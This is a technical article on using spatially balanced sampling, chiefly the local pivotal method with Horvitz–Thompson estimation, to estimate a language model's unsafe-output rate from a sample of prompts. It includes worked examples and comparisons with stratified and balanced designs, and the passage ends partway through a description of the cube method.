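# Spatially balanced sampling of prompts for estimating a language model's unsafe-output rate

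## The unsafe-output rate and the error of a random sample

Developers and outside evaluators test a language model for safety by running it on a long list of prompts and recording how often its answers break a safety policy. Each prompt requires one run of the model and one judgement of its answer, by a person or a second model. This is expensive for tens of thousands of prompts, so evaluators often run only a sample and estimate the unsafe-output rate for the whole list. Spatially balanced sampling is one way to draw that sample. It comes from environmental surveys, in which statisticians spread measuring sites over a map so that two sites are rarely close together. For prompts, the map is a space of numerical features computed from the text, and evaluators hope to get a more precise estimate from the same number of judgements.

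Most of the evidence for spatially balanced sampling comes from survey statistics, in studies of forests, lakes and simulated populations. The closest work on language models mostly measures accuracy, and the closest on harmful material measures how much of it people see on a platform. Applying these findings to unsafe outputs is an extrapolation, though the basic theory still applies unchanged.

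### The pool, the outcome and the judge

The pool is the finite list of N prompts whose rate the evaluator wants. For prompt number i, the model writes an output and the judge compares it with a written policy. The outcome y_i is 1 if the judge labels the output unsafe and 0 if not. The unsafe-output rate is the average outcome over the pool:

θ = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_N) / N

*On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) treats a proportion as the mean of zeros and ones, so that the same theory applies to yes-or-no attributes as to incomes or ages.

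Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and an unsafe one on the next. Then y_i records the outcome of a single run, and θ is the average, over the pool, of each prompt's probability of producing an unsafe answer. The worked example below assumes one fixed output per prompt, which simplifies the arithmetic and hardly changes the result.

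The rate also depends on the judge, because a stricter policy or a different grading model gives a different θ for the same outputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) deals with this by fixing a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and defining every reported rate as the result of grading with that prompt. A judge's mistakes would distort the rate even if the evaluator ran every prompt in the pool, so they need a correction separate from the sampling.

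### Which prompts the answer is about

An estimate of θ describes only the pool. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish, for accuracy tests, between a model's average loss on a fixed pool and its expected loss over the distribution from which the pool came. Their method estimates the average on the pool. If a pool of 20,000 prompts were a random draw from a much larger stream with a 2% rate, then judging all 20,000 would still leave a typical error of about 0.1 percentage points as an estimate for the stream. This error is small, but few safety pools are random draws from a larger set of prompts.

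Many safety benchmarks consist of prompts chosen because they cause trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much rates on such prompts can differ from production rates. They sampled user turns uniformly from a deployed model's logs, had a new model write the next reply to each, and compared the resulting rates with the new model's rates after release. To forecast production rates from a benchmark of challenging prompts, they had to fit a line, on logarithmic scales, relating earlier models' benchmark results to their production rates. A category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, which is a small sample. The benchmark correctly predicted whether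 the rate would rise or fall in 7 of them, about as many as guessing would, and the replayed traffic did so in 12.

A rate over logged use also needs weights. Suppose the pool lists each distinct prompt once, and prompt i occurred c_i times in the logs. The rate over use is then

θ_use = Σ c_i y_i / Σ c_i

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence at Pinterest by this formula, with c_i as the number of views an item received in a day. The weights can change the rate a great deal. If 400 of 20,000 distinct prompts produce unsafe outputs, the unweighted rate is 2%. But if each of those 400 occurred once in the logs and each of the other 19,600 occurred 51 times, the rate weighted by use is 400 in a million, or 0.04%. An evaluator who draws turns uniformly from the logs, as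 Williams and colleagues did, needs no explicit weights, because a prompt that occurred 51 times has 51 entries in the logs.

### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

A sampling design is the random procedure for choosing which n prompts the evaluator runs. It gives each prompt an inclusion probability π_i, the chance that the prompt enters the sample, and each pair of prompts a joint inclusion probability π_ij, the chance that both enter. The most basic design is simple random sampling, which draws prompts without replacement and makes every set of n prompts equally likely. Every π_i then equals the sampling fraction f = n/N.

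Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the standard estimator for designs in which the inclusion probabilities may differ. Divide each sampled outcome by its inclusion probability, add up, and divide by N:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ y_i / π_i, summing over the sampled prompts

In *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) interpret the weight 1/π_i as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents. If the evaluator draws 500 of 20,000 prompts with equal probabilities, each sampled prompt represents 40, and the estimator reduces to the share of unsafe outputs in the sample. To estimate the rate over use, the evaluator replaces y_i with c_i y_i and N with the total number of occurrences.

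The proof that the estimator is unbiased takes two lines. Let I_i be 1 if the design selects prompt i and 0 otherwise, so that its expected value E(I_i) is π_i. The outcomes are fixed numbers, and only the selection is random:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ I_i y_i / π_i, now summing over the whole pool

E(θ̂) = (1/N) Σ E(I_i) y_i / π_i = (1/N) Σ y_i = θ

The proof of unbiasedness does not require the design to select prompts independently, and it does not use the joint probabilities π_ij. An evaluator can therefore make it unlikely, or even impossible, for two similar prompts to enter the sample together, and the estimate stays unbiased as long as each π_i keeps its known value. The proof also requires no assumption about how risk relates to the features of a prompt. If the features don't predict risk, the estimate may be imprecise but remains unbiased.

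It does need every π_i to be positive. Dagdoug and Haziza say surveys commonly break this condition in two ways, by using a list that omits part of the population or by deliberately excluding units below some threshold. The equivalent of such a cutoff for prompts would be to skip every prompt that a simple filter scores as harmless. If 100 of the 400 unsafe outputs come from skipped prompts, the estimates centre on 1.5% instead of 2%, and sampling more of the remaining prompts does not correct this bias.

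### How far a single draw can miss

Neyman defined an unbiased estimator in 1934 as one whose mean over repeated samples equals the quantity sought. An evaluator draws only one sample, and the estimate from it can still be far from the true value. The usual measure of the typical size of this error is the standard error, the square root of the estimator's variance.

For simple random sampling the variance has a closed form, which Greene and Dasgupta (2026), in *Variance Estimation Under Local Pivotal Methods*, write as

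Var(θ̂) = (1 − n/N) S² / n

where S² is the variance of the outcomes in the pool, with divisor N − 1. For outcomes of 0 and 1 it equals θ(1 − θ) × N/(N − 1). The factor 1 − n/N reflects the fact that a sample drawn without replacement uses up the pool, and at n = N no sampling error remains.

The baseline case from here on is a pool of N = 20,000 prompts with a true rate of 2% and a simple random sample of n = 500. The pool contains 400 unsafe outputs, and the sample contains 10 on average. S² is 0.0196, the variance of the estimated rate is 0.975 × 0.0196 / 500, and the standard error is 0.62 percentage points, almost a third of the true rate.

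| Prompts judged | Unsafe outputs expected | Standard error (percentage points) | Standard error relative to the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 10 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.43 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 0.30 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.17 | 9% |

When the true rate is 2%, only about one sample of 500 in eight contains exactly 10 unsafe outputs. About 6% of samples contain five or fewer, giving an estimate of 1% or below, and about 8% contain fifteen or more, giving an estimate of 3% or above. An evaluator comparing two models with true rates of 2% and 3% could easily rank them in the wrong order.

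The standard error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so adding judgements reduces it slowly. Halving it from 0.62 to 0.31 points takes about 1,860 prompts, a little under four times the original sample. Without the 1 − n/N factor, it would take exactly four times. A better design would have to reach the same error with fewer judgements.

The baseline describes a pool rich in risky prompts, and the unsafe-output rate is much harder to measure in ordinary traffic. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI described re-running about 100,000 public conversations and noted that a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a behaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%. For a sample of 500, the same calculation gives a rate of about 0.6%. The misbehaviour with the largest forecast error in the study by Williams and colleagues occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 production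 turns, so about five in six samples of 500 turns would contain no instance of it. A sample of 500 is too small to measure such a rare behaviour, even if it is carefully spread.

### Where the design enters the error

When all inclusion probabilities equal f, the estimate is the number of unsafe outputs in the sample divided by n, so it is enough to follow the variance of that number. The general variance formula for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, applied to a pool with M unsafe outputs, splits it into two parts:

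M f (1 − f) + Σ (π_ij − f²), summing over all ordered pairs of different unsafe prompts

In the baseline, the first term is 400 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 9.75, and it is the same for every design with these inclusion probabilities. The sum over pairs depends on the design. Under simple random sampling, π_ij is slightly less than f² for every pair, so the sum is only −0.19. The total is 9.56, and its square root is 3.09 unsafe outputs out of 500, which matches the earlier figure of 0.62 percentage points.

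To reduce the error with the same 500 judgements, a design has to select pairs of unsafe prompts together less often than simple random sampling does. The evaluator does not know beforehand which prompts are unsafe, but can know which ones resemble each other. With n fixed, the joint inclusion probabilities involving any prompt i add up to (n − 1)π_i, so a design that selects similar prompts together less often must select other pairs together more often. The gain therefore depends on unsafe prompts resembling other unsafe prompts.

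### From districts and lakes to embeddings

Survey statisticians have long used resemblance between units. Neyman's 1934 paper criticized purposive selection, in which the investigator picks units so that known averages in the sample match those of the population. The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had chosen 29 of Italy's 214 districts this way to preserve a sample of the 1921 census, and were dissatisfied with the estimates of population growth it gave. Neyman favoured stratified sampling, a term he credited to the statistician Arthur Bowley. In this method, the investigator divides the population into groups, or strata, and samples each one, so that every group is covered while selection within it remains random.

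Strata work well when the groups are obvious. In environmental surveys they often aren't, but the locations of the sites are known. In 2004 Stevens and Olsen, in *Spatially Balanced Sampling of Natural Resources*, explained why location helps. Neighbouring trees compete for the same nutrients and live under the same weather and pollution, so measuring both adds little to measuring one. They also noted that dividing a large population, such as the 21,000 lakes of the northeastern United States, into compact strata takes considerable work. Their design instead arranges the sites along a line, in a partly random order that tends to keep neighbours close, and selects sites at regular intervals.

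*Spatially Balanced Sampling through the Pivotal Method* (Grafström, Lundström and Schelin, 2012) introduced the local pivotal method, which makes nearby units unlikely to be sampled together while preserving each unit's preset inclusion probability. The method needs only a distance between units, which doesn't have to be geographical. It can be computed from any auxiliary variables, meaning features known for every unit before outcomes are measured. Greene and Dasgupta illustrate this with student essays. Average sentence length and variety of vocabulary are known for all the essays before grading, and essays that are alike on both will probably receive similar grades, so a sample that leaves out part of that two-dimensional space gives a less precise estimate of the average grade.

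An embedding can give each prompt a position in space. It is a vector, typically of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, that a trained model computes from the text. Training arranges the vectors so that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. For example, two differently worded requests for help with picking a lock should be near each other and far from a question about bread. Computing an embedding usually takes far fewer resources than running a large model and judging its answer, and it can be done for the whole pool in advance. The hypothesis to test is that nearby prompts carry similar risk. If they do, judging two neighbours gives partly redundant information, so a sample that avoids neighbours provides more information per judgement.

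Robertson, Price and colleagues (2026) state in *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* that how well designs of this kind work depends on whether the chosen space captures the relevant variation in the outcome. For example, a pool might contain two prompts that ask for the same phishing email in different words and get unsafe outputs, and two that ask for the same bread recipe and get safe ones. The true rate is 50%, and the evaluator can judge two prompts. Simple random sampling has six equally likely pairs, of which four give an estimate of 50%, one gives 100% and one gives 0%, so the standard error is 29 percentage points. If the features capture this difference by placing the two prompts of each kind next to each other, and the design never draws neighbours, only the four mixed pairs remain. Each prompt still has an inclusion probability of one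 half, and the estimate is always 50%.

Suppose instead that the features mostly track prompt length, and that each phishing prompt ends up beside a bread prompt. The same rule now excludes two of the mixed pairs. Of the four pairs left, two give 50%, one gives 100% and one gives 0%. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error rises to 35 percentage points. Its variance ratio, the variance under this design divided by the variance under simple random sampling of the same size, is 1.5.

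## Drawing a well-spread sample with the local pivotal method

With four prompts, an evaluator can list every possible sample and strike out the ones that contain neighbours. A pool of 20,000 has too many possible samples of 500 to list, and estimation still requires the exact inclusion probability of every prompt. The local pivotal method instead makes a long series of small random decisions, each between two nearby prompts, and the prompts left at the end are the sample.

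Greene and Dasgupta trace the arithmetic to the pivotal method, which Jean-Claude Deville and Yves Tillé published in 1998. That method works on pairs picked at random, and Grafström and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to neighbours instead. Olofsson, Grafström and Lundström (2023), in *Enhancing Precision with the Local Pivotal Method*, name the Swedish national forest inventory among the local method's users.

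### The algorithm

The evaluator supplies the inclusion probabilities π_i, which must add up to n, and a way to measure the distance between any two prompts. Each prompt gets a marker δ_i, which starts at π_i. A prompt is undecided as long as its marker lies strictly between 0 and 1. The method then repeats these steps until no undecided prompt remains:

1. Pick an undecided prompt i at random.
2. Find its nearest neighbour j among the other undecided prompts, breaking ties at random.
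3. Update the two markers by one of the two rules below.
4. Remove any prompt whose marker has reached 0 or 1. A marker of 1 means that the prompt is in the sample, and a marker of 0 means that it is not.

If the sum s = δ_i + δ_j is less than 1, one marker becomes s and the other becomes 0. Prompt i gets s with probability δ_i / s, and prompt j gets it with probability δ_j / s. For example, if the markers are 0.2 and 0.3, the first prompt's marker becomes 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6.

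If s is 1 or more, one marker becomes 1 and the other becomes s − 1. Prompt i's marker becomes 1 with probability (1 − δ_j) / (2 − s), and prompt j's does with probability (1 − δ_i) / (2 − s). With markers of 0.9 and 0.3, the first prompt enters the sample at this step with probability 0.875, and the second prompt's marker becomes 0.2. Otherwise, the second prompt enters and the first prompt's marker becomes 0.2.

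Every update settles at least one prompt's marker at 0 or 1, so the method needs at most N updates. The markers sum to n at the start, and no update changes that sum, so exactly n prompts end with a marker of 1.

In the baseline case of 500 prompts from 20,000, each marker starts at 0.025, so the markers of 40 prompts add up to one place in the sample. Most updates therefore eliminate one of two similar prompts and add its marker to the other's. A prompt that enters the sample has usually accumulated the markers of a few dozen nearby prompts, so a second sampled prompt is rarely close by.

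### Why the inclusion probabilities stay exact

Take a single update, with the pair and its current markers given. Under the first rule, the expected new marker of prompt i is

s × δ_i / s + 0 × δ_j / s = δ_i

Under the second rule it is

[1 × (1 − δ_j) + (s − 1) × (1 − δ_i)] / (2 − s)

Substituting δ_i + δ_j for s in the numerator and multiplying out gives δ_i (2 − s), so the whole expression is again δ_i. The same holds for prompt j by symmetry, and the update does not change the other markers. The expected value of each marker δ_i therefore stays at π_i throughout the procedure. At the end, each marker is either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability that it equals 1. Prompt i therefore enters the sample with probability exactly π_i.

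The proof doesn't require j to be the nearest neighbour of i. The choice of pair can depend on anything fixed before the random draw for that update, including the results of earlier updates. A fast search that sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour therefore cannot bias the estimate. But if an evaluator picks among finished samples, for example by drawing ten and keeping the one that looks best spread, the inclusion probabilities are no longer the π_i, and the Horvitz–Thompson weights are wrong.

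Anyone who writes their own version can easily check it with an example from *Balanced and Spatially Balanced Sampling*, Grafström and Prentius's manual for the R package BalancedSampling. The example draws 10,000 samples from ten units whose inclusion probabilities run from 0.2 to 0.9, then prints how often each unit appeared. These frequencies should usually match the inclusion probabilities to within about one percentage point.

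### A pool of six prompts

Suppose the pool contains three rewordings of a request for a phishing email, A1, A2 and A3, and three rewordings of a request for a bread recipe, B1, B2 and B3. The prompts within each group lie close together, and the two groups lie far apart. The evaluator can judge two of the six prompts, so every marker starts at 1/3.

Say the method first picks A1, whose nearest neighbour is A2. Their markers add up to 2/3, so the first rule applies, and each prompt is equally likely to get the sum. Suppose A2 gets it and A1 leaves. The next pick is B3, with B1 as its neighbour, and B3 moves to 2/3 while B1 leaves. Then the method picks A3. Its nearest undecided neighbour is A2, and 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so the second rule applies. A2 enters the sample with probability (1 − 1/3) / (2 − 1) = 2/3, A3 enters with probability 1/3, and whichever is not chosen drops to 0. The method chooses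 between B2 and B3 for the last place in the same way.

Every run ends with one prompt from each group. The three markers in a group add up to 1, and updates within the group preserve that sum. If only one prompt in a group were undecided, its marker would be strictly between 0 and 1 while the others were 0 or 1, so the total could not be 1. The last two prompts in a group are therefore always decided together. This means an undecided prompt always has an undecided neighbour in its own group, and the method never pairs an A with a B. The selection probabilities are also correct. A3 enters with probability 1/3, and A1 enters with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

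Simple random sampling chooses among 15 equally likely pairs, 6 of which come from a single group, so it draws both prompts from one group 40% of the time. If all the phishing prompts get unsafe outputs and all the bread prompts get safe ones, the true rate is 50%. The estimate from a simple random sample is 50% with probability 0.6, 0% with probability 0.2 and 100% with probability 0.2. Its variance is 0.1, so its standard error is about 32 percentage points. The local pivotal method gives an estimate of 50% every time, so its variance is zero.

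The inclusion probabilities in a real group rarely add up to a whole number. In the baseline, they add up to exactly 1 for a group of 40 near-identical prompts, but to 1.5 for a group of 60. After the group of 60 has filled one place in the sample, its last undecided prompt may be left with a probability of 0.5, and the method then has to pair it with a prompt from outside the group.

The evaluator doesn't have to define any of these groups. Tillé and Wilhelm point out in *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) that spreading a sample over non-spatial features in effect stratifies it for any region of the feature space, including regions nobody thought of beforehand.

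### Two variants, and how evenly they spread

The steps above describe the LPM2 variant. The other variant, LPM1, updates the pair in step 3 only if i is also the nearest neighbour of j. Otherwise, it picks a new prompt and starts again.

The condition matters when a group has only one undecided prompt left. Suppose that prompt has a marker of 0.5 and its nearest undecided neighbours belong to a group of 60 that has hardly started. LPM2 may pair the leftover prompt with a member of the larger group straight away and move the 0.5 into that group, raising its total from 1.5 to 2. If this happens again with a leftover from another group, the larger group can end up with three sampled prompts. This can't happen with LPM1 when the groups are tight and well separated, because each member's nearest neighbour is in the same group. The larger group therefore settles internally first and ends up with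 one or two sampled prompts.

Achieving this extra spread takes more computing time. LPM1 needs a second search to check that two units are mutual neighbours, and it starts again with a new pair whenever they are not. Olofsson and colleagues consider LPM2 sufficient for most practical purposes. The R package also offers a compromise, lpm1s, which still updates only mutual neighbours but finds them faster. It selects mutual pairs with different probabilities from LPM1, so it is a slightly different design.

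Statisticians usually measure spread with an index from Stevens and Olsen. Assign every prompt in the pool to the nearest sampled prompt, and let v_i be the sum of the inclusion probabilities assigned to sampled prompt i. The index is

B = (1/n) Σ (v_i − 1)², summing over the sampled prompts

In a perfectly spread sample, every v_i is 1 and B is 0. For the baseline, this would mean that each of the 500 sampled prompts is the closest sampled prompt to exactly 40 prompts in the pool.

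When Olofsson and colleagues drew 100 points from 10,000 scattered over a square, B averaged 0.065 under LPM2 and 0.313 for independent random points. The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. When Robertson and colleagues used LPM2 to draw 50 of 1,000 points, the ratio of B to its value under simple random sampling was 0.25 with two features, 0.52 with five, 0.79 with ten and 0.89 with twenty. These results are discouraging for embeddings with hundreds of coordinates. The loss may be smaller for real prompts, however, because embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others, while the simulated points filled every dimension evenly.

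A low B also doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Robertson and colleagues tested the effect of pairing by keeping the update rules and changing only how units were paired. They used 155 soil measurements from the floodplain of the river Meuse, sampling 20 at a time. Pairing at random gave a typical error of 10.1% for total cadmium and 7.4% for total lead. Pairing neighbours by location, elevation and organic matter reduced these to 6.7% and 6.0%. The improvement was much larger for cadmium than for lead, even though both were measured at the same sites and paired using the same features. The benefit could vary just as much between two kinds of unsafe output.

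### Searching for neighbours in a large pool

Almost all the computing time goes into step 2. The simplest search measures the distance from the picked prompt to every other undecided prompt. With this search, LPM2 computes about 200 million distances for 20,000 prompts, which an ordinary computer can handle even for long embeddings. For a million prompts, it computes 2,500 times as many.

The usual remedy is a k-d tree, which splits the pool into two boxes along one feature, splits each box along another, and so on until each box holds only a few prompts. A search can then skip every box too far away to contain the nearest neighbour. BalancedSampling uses such a tree by default, with up to 50 units per box, and SamplingBigData's *Local Pivotal Method* (2018) is another R implementation that uses one.

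Trees work well with a handful of features but badly with hundreds. About nine rounds of halving divide 20,000 prompts into boxes of 50 or fewer, so each box restricts at most about nine coordinates and leaves the others free. With hundreds of coordinates, the search can rule out few boxes and computes most of the distances anyway. An evaluator with a very large pool can reduce the number of coordinates first or use an approximate neighbour search, which the proof of unbiasedness allows.

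In R, the BalancedSampling package draws the sample with one line of code once the probabilities and features are ready. It uses Euclidean distance, which gives the same nearest neighbours as cosine similarity, the measure most people use for text, if the evaluator first scales every embedding to length one. As Greene and Dasgupta note, features of different kinds, such as a risk score and a prompt's length, need comparable scales. Otherwise, the feature with the largest numbers will determine which prompts are neighbours. Olofsson and colleagues describe a MATLAB version that accepts any distance function but needs a lot of memory, and they recommend it for populations of 10,000 or fewer.

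The hlpm2 function in the R package also seems useful for safety testing. It draws a well-spread sample and splits it into parts that are each well spread. An evaluator could judge the first part, look at the results, and still have a balanced sample after adding the second.

### Other designs with the same aim

*Spatial sampling* (Favre-Martinoz, Fontaine and colleagues), a handbook chapter from the French statistics office INSEE, divides spatial designs into two families. Designs in the first, which includes the local pivotal method, change inclusion probabilities locally. Designs in the second arrange the units along a line and sample from it.

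Generalized random-tessellation stratified sampling, the 2004 design by Stevens and Olsen, belongs to the second family. It orders the sites, gives each one a segment of length π_i on a line, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, and selects the sites whose segments contain that point or any point a whole number of units further along. A segment of length π_i contains one of these points with probability π_i, so the inclusion probabilities are also exact here. The weakness of this design is that any path through a space of several dimensions puts some close neighbours far apart, so the design can select both. Stevens and Olsen built their ordering for maps, so an evaluator would need a different one for prompts, such as a short path through all the embeddings. Favre-Martinoz and colleagues list a design that uses such a path.

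The pivotal updates can also be applied to a list in fixed order, with each surviving unit paired with the next one on the list. Chauvet (2012), in *On a characterization of ordered pivotal sampling*, proved that this gives the same design as a version of systematic sampling by Deville, for which formulas for the joint inclusion probabilities already existed. No workable formulas exist for the local pivotal method, which makes it harder to compute a confidence interval.

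Spatially correlated Poisson sampling goes through the prompts one at a time. It selects prompt j with its current probability π_j, sets I_j to 1 or 0 accordingly, and adjusts every prompt i that is still waiting:

new π_i = π_i − (I_j − π_j) × w_ij

The weights w_ij are non-negative and sum to 1 for each j. The closest prompts receive weight first, each as much as possible without pushing its probability outside the range from 0 to 1. Selecting a prompt therefore lowers its neighbours' chances of selection, and skipping it raises them. The Statistics Canada article *Coordination of spatially balanced samples* shows that the adjustment leaves the overall inclusion probabilities unchanged, because I_j − π_j is zero on average.

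In the six-prompt pool, selecting A1 gives A2 and A3 a weight of 1/2 each and lowers both their inclusion probabilities to 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0. Passing over A1 raises both to 1/2, and one of the two is then selected. The sample again contains one prompt from each group. The practical difference is that each prompt's selection can depend on its own random number. BalancedSampling lets the user supply these numbers, and an evaluator who reuses them after adding prompts to the pool should get a new sample that overlaps heavily with the old one. The evaluator then needs fewer new judgements, as long as the model is the same.

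Balanced acceptance sampling picks points from the space rather than from a list of units. It uses a Halton sequence, a fixed series of points that fills a box evenly. In one dimension, the series begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, and each new point falls in a gap left by the earlier ones. The method starts at a random place in the series and keeps the points that land in the study area. This suits a forest or a coastline. Embedded prompts tend to cluster in small parts of their space, so most points would land where there is no prompt, and the method looks like a poor fit.

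In *Spatial Spread Sampling Using Weakly Associated Vectors* (2019), Jauslin and Tillé change many inclusion probabilities at once. Each step moves the whole list of probabilities forwards or backwards at random along a direction until at least one reaches 0 or 1. The odds of the two moves are set so that the expected change is zero. The method uses directions that barely change the total probability in any small neighbourhood, so a neighbourhood that starts with a total of 1 should end with about one sampled unit. Finding these directions takes more computation than comparing two neighbours, which could be a problem for large pools.

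Linear assignment sampling, which Robertson and colleagues published in 2025, starts from many complete candidate samples that together contain each unit in proportion to its inclusion probability. The algorithm exchanges units between candidates whenever this improves their average spread, then picks one candidate at random. An exchange doesn't change how often a unit occurs among the candidates, so the inclusion probabilities stay the same. With six prompts, the candidates might be {A1, A2}, {A3, B1} and {B2, B3}. Exchanging A2 for B2 gives {A1, B2}, {A3, B1} and {A2, B3}, so every candidate is well spread.

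Some methods that spread a sample do not control the inclusion probabilities. Pantalone, Benedetti and Piersimoni (2022), in *Spbsampling*, describe designs that start from a simple random sample and repeatedly swap units in and out, favouring swaps that increase the distances within the sample. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator requires the inclusion probabilities, which are unknown when the procedure runs on raw distances, so the user must first rescale the distance matrix. They also warn against always picking the single most spread sample, because that choice is not random and the theory of random sampling no longer applies.

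For most prompt pools, the local pivotal method is probably the sensible default of these methods. It works directly from distances, handles unequal probabilities without modification, and has mature software. Spatially correlated Poisson sampling is preferable mainly when the overlap between repeated samples matters.

### Clusters as strata

A procedure more familiar to many evaluators is to cluster the embeddings with k-means, treat the clusters as strata, and draw some prompts from each. K-means divides the pool into k groups so that prompts lie close to the centre of their own group.

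The first difficulty is that the clusters differ in size. If an evaluator makes 500 clusters and draws one prompt from each, a prompt in a cluster of 10 has an inclusion probability of 1/10, and a prompt in a cluster of 160 has 1/160. The estimator remains unbiased with the correct weights, but one unsafe output from the large cluster counts for 16 times as much as one from the small cluster, and such uneven weights can easily increase the variance. With 50 larger clusters and about ten draws from each, rounding the number of draws per cluster matters less, but the ten prompts from a cluster can still be close together.

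Panahbehagh, Mohebbi and HosseiniNasab (2025), in *Intelligent n-Means Spatial Sampling*, solve the size problem by building n clusters so that the inclusion probabilities in each cluster add up to exactly 1. Their algorithm copies each unit in proportion to its inclusion probability and runs a version of k-means that forces clusters of equal size. It then orders the clusters along a short path and cuts the path wherever the running total of inclusion probabilities reaches a whole number. A unit that lies across a cut belongs partly to both clusters. In their examples with 100 units, the cluster totals were visibly unequal with ordinary k-means and all equal to 1 with the new method.

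Pantalone and colleagues explain why the borders between clusters still matter, even when the clusters are equal in size. The baseline draws one prompt independently from each of 500 clusters of 40. Two prompts from different clusters are therefore both selected with probability 1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600, whether they are near-duplicates on either side of a border or have nothing in common. The local pivotal method would make this probability very small for the near-duplicates. With many features, this could be a disadvantage for clusters, because a large share of the prompts in a high-dimensional cluster lie near its edge.

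Strata have their own advantages. An evaluator can read through the clusters, name them and report a rate for each. The joint inclusion probabilities are also known. If the pool already has sensible categories, such as types of harm, the evaluator can also stratify by category and run the local pivotal method within each one.

### Results outside survey sampling

Olofsson and colleagues wanted to show that the local pivotal method is useful well beyond forests. They applied it to problems in which a computer program produces each outcome, which brings them closer to model evaluation than a soil survey is. In each case they drew a large pool of random inputs, selected a few with LPM2, and ran the expensive calculation only on those. A simple random sample from such a pool is equivalent to independent draws, so their comparison with independent draws gives the variance ratio directly:

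| Quantity estimated | Sample size | Standard deviation, independent draws | Standard deviation, local pivotal method | Variance ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 100 | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Price of a stock option | 100 | 0.899 | 0.307 | 0.12 |
| Price of a stock option | 1,000 | 0.365 | 0.116 | 0.10 |
| Average that depends on 1 input in 1,000 | 100 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 0.91 |
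| Average that depends on 1 input in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.35 | 2.04 | 0.37 |

For the first quantity, drawing the same number of points from each of ten equal strata gave a standard deviation of 0.003, about as low as the local pivotal method's. However, equal strata are easy to define on a line.

These variance ratios are far better than an evaluator should expect for prompts. In each of these problems, the method spread the sample over a single known number that completely determines the outcome, and no embedding predicts unsafe outputs that well.

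Two other applications resemble a safety test more closely, because each run has a yes-or-no outcome. Olofsson and colleagues simulated a rainforest and a hydropower generator from random starting conditions and estimated the share of safe starts. They called a start unsafe if the system failed to return to its normal state. They used 50 starts per setting for the one-variable rainforest model and 500 for the four-variable generator model, where some data points took several days to compute. Spreading the starts made the estimates visibly less variable in both cases, but the results appear only as plots, without a variance ratio.

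In their experiments, a pool ten times as large as the sample was enough for a substantial gain, and going beyond a hundred times added little. The baseline pool is 40 times as large as the sample, which is within that range. Pool size matters mostly to evaluators who can easily collect more prompts from the same source, since each extra prompt only has to be embedded unless the method selects it.

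The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to rare unsafe outputs. Only inputs above the 99.9th percentile contribute to the average, so a sample of 100 contains a contributing input about one time in ten, and spreading the sample can hardly change that. Even with a perfect feature, the variance fell by only 9%. Spreading is more likely to help with the baseline, where the sample is expected to contain 10 unsafe outputs, but a pool with a rate of 0.1% would have the same problem at n = 100.

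Olofsson and colleagues reduced the standard deviation much more by combining the local pivotal method with importance sampling, which draws more inputs from the region that matters and gives each of them less weight. With 100 inputs, importance sampling alone reduced the standard deviation from 11.1 to 0.61, and adding the local pivotal method reduced it to 0.15. Similarly, prompts that look risky can be given higher inclusion probabilities, which the local pivotal method can use without modification.

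## Matching the pool's totals and its whole distribution

Suppose that 2,400 of the 20,000 prompts in the baseline pool are in German. Simple random samples of 500 contain 60 German prompts on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 50 or 70 would not be unusual. If the model produces unsafe output more often in German, a sample with 70 German prompts will tend to overestimate the unsafe-output rate. The local pivotal method helps only if the chosen features place German prompts near each other. In balanced sampling, the evaluator instead chooses auxiliary variables, such as language, harm category and length, and draws a sample that reproduces the pool's totals for them.

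Deville and Tillé (2004), in *Efficient balanced sampling*, define balance by one equation for each balancing variable x:

Σ x_i / π_i over the sampled prompts = Σ x_i over the whole pool

The left side is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of a total that the evaluator already knows. In the baseline, every sampled prompt has a weight of 40. If x_i is 1 for German prompts and 0 for the rest, the sample must contain 2,400 / 40 = 60 German prompts. If x_i is the number of words in prompt i, the sample must have the same average length as the pool. Setting x_i = π_i fixes the sample size at n.

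Each outcome equals a weighted sum of the balancing variables plus a remainder e_i. In a balanced sample the weighted sum contributes no error, so all the error in the estimated rate comes from the remainders.

### The cube method

Drawing samples repeatedly until one is balanced changes the inclusion probabilities, as Hasler, Eustache and Tillé (2026) point out in *In Search of the Most Balanced Sampling Design*. For example, if the average prompt has 180 words, a single prompt of 30,000 words raises the average of a sample of 500 by about 60 words. An evaluator who rejects samples with the wrong average length would almost never accept one that contains that prompt.

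Deville and Tillé's cube method keeps the probabilities exact. As in the local pivotal method, each prompt has a marker that starts at π_i and ends at 0 or 1. The N markers together define a point in an N-dimensional cube, and each corner of the cube is a possible sample. The points that satisfy the balancing equations form a flat slice through the cube. The first part of the method, the flight phase, is a random walk inside this slice:

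1. Choose a direction, meaning a change u_i for each undecided prompt, such that Σ x_i u_i / π_i = 0 for every balancing variable.
2. Find the largest possible step forwards, λ₁, and backwards, λ₂, before some marker reaches 0 or 1.
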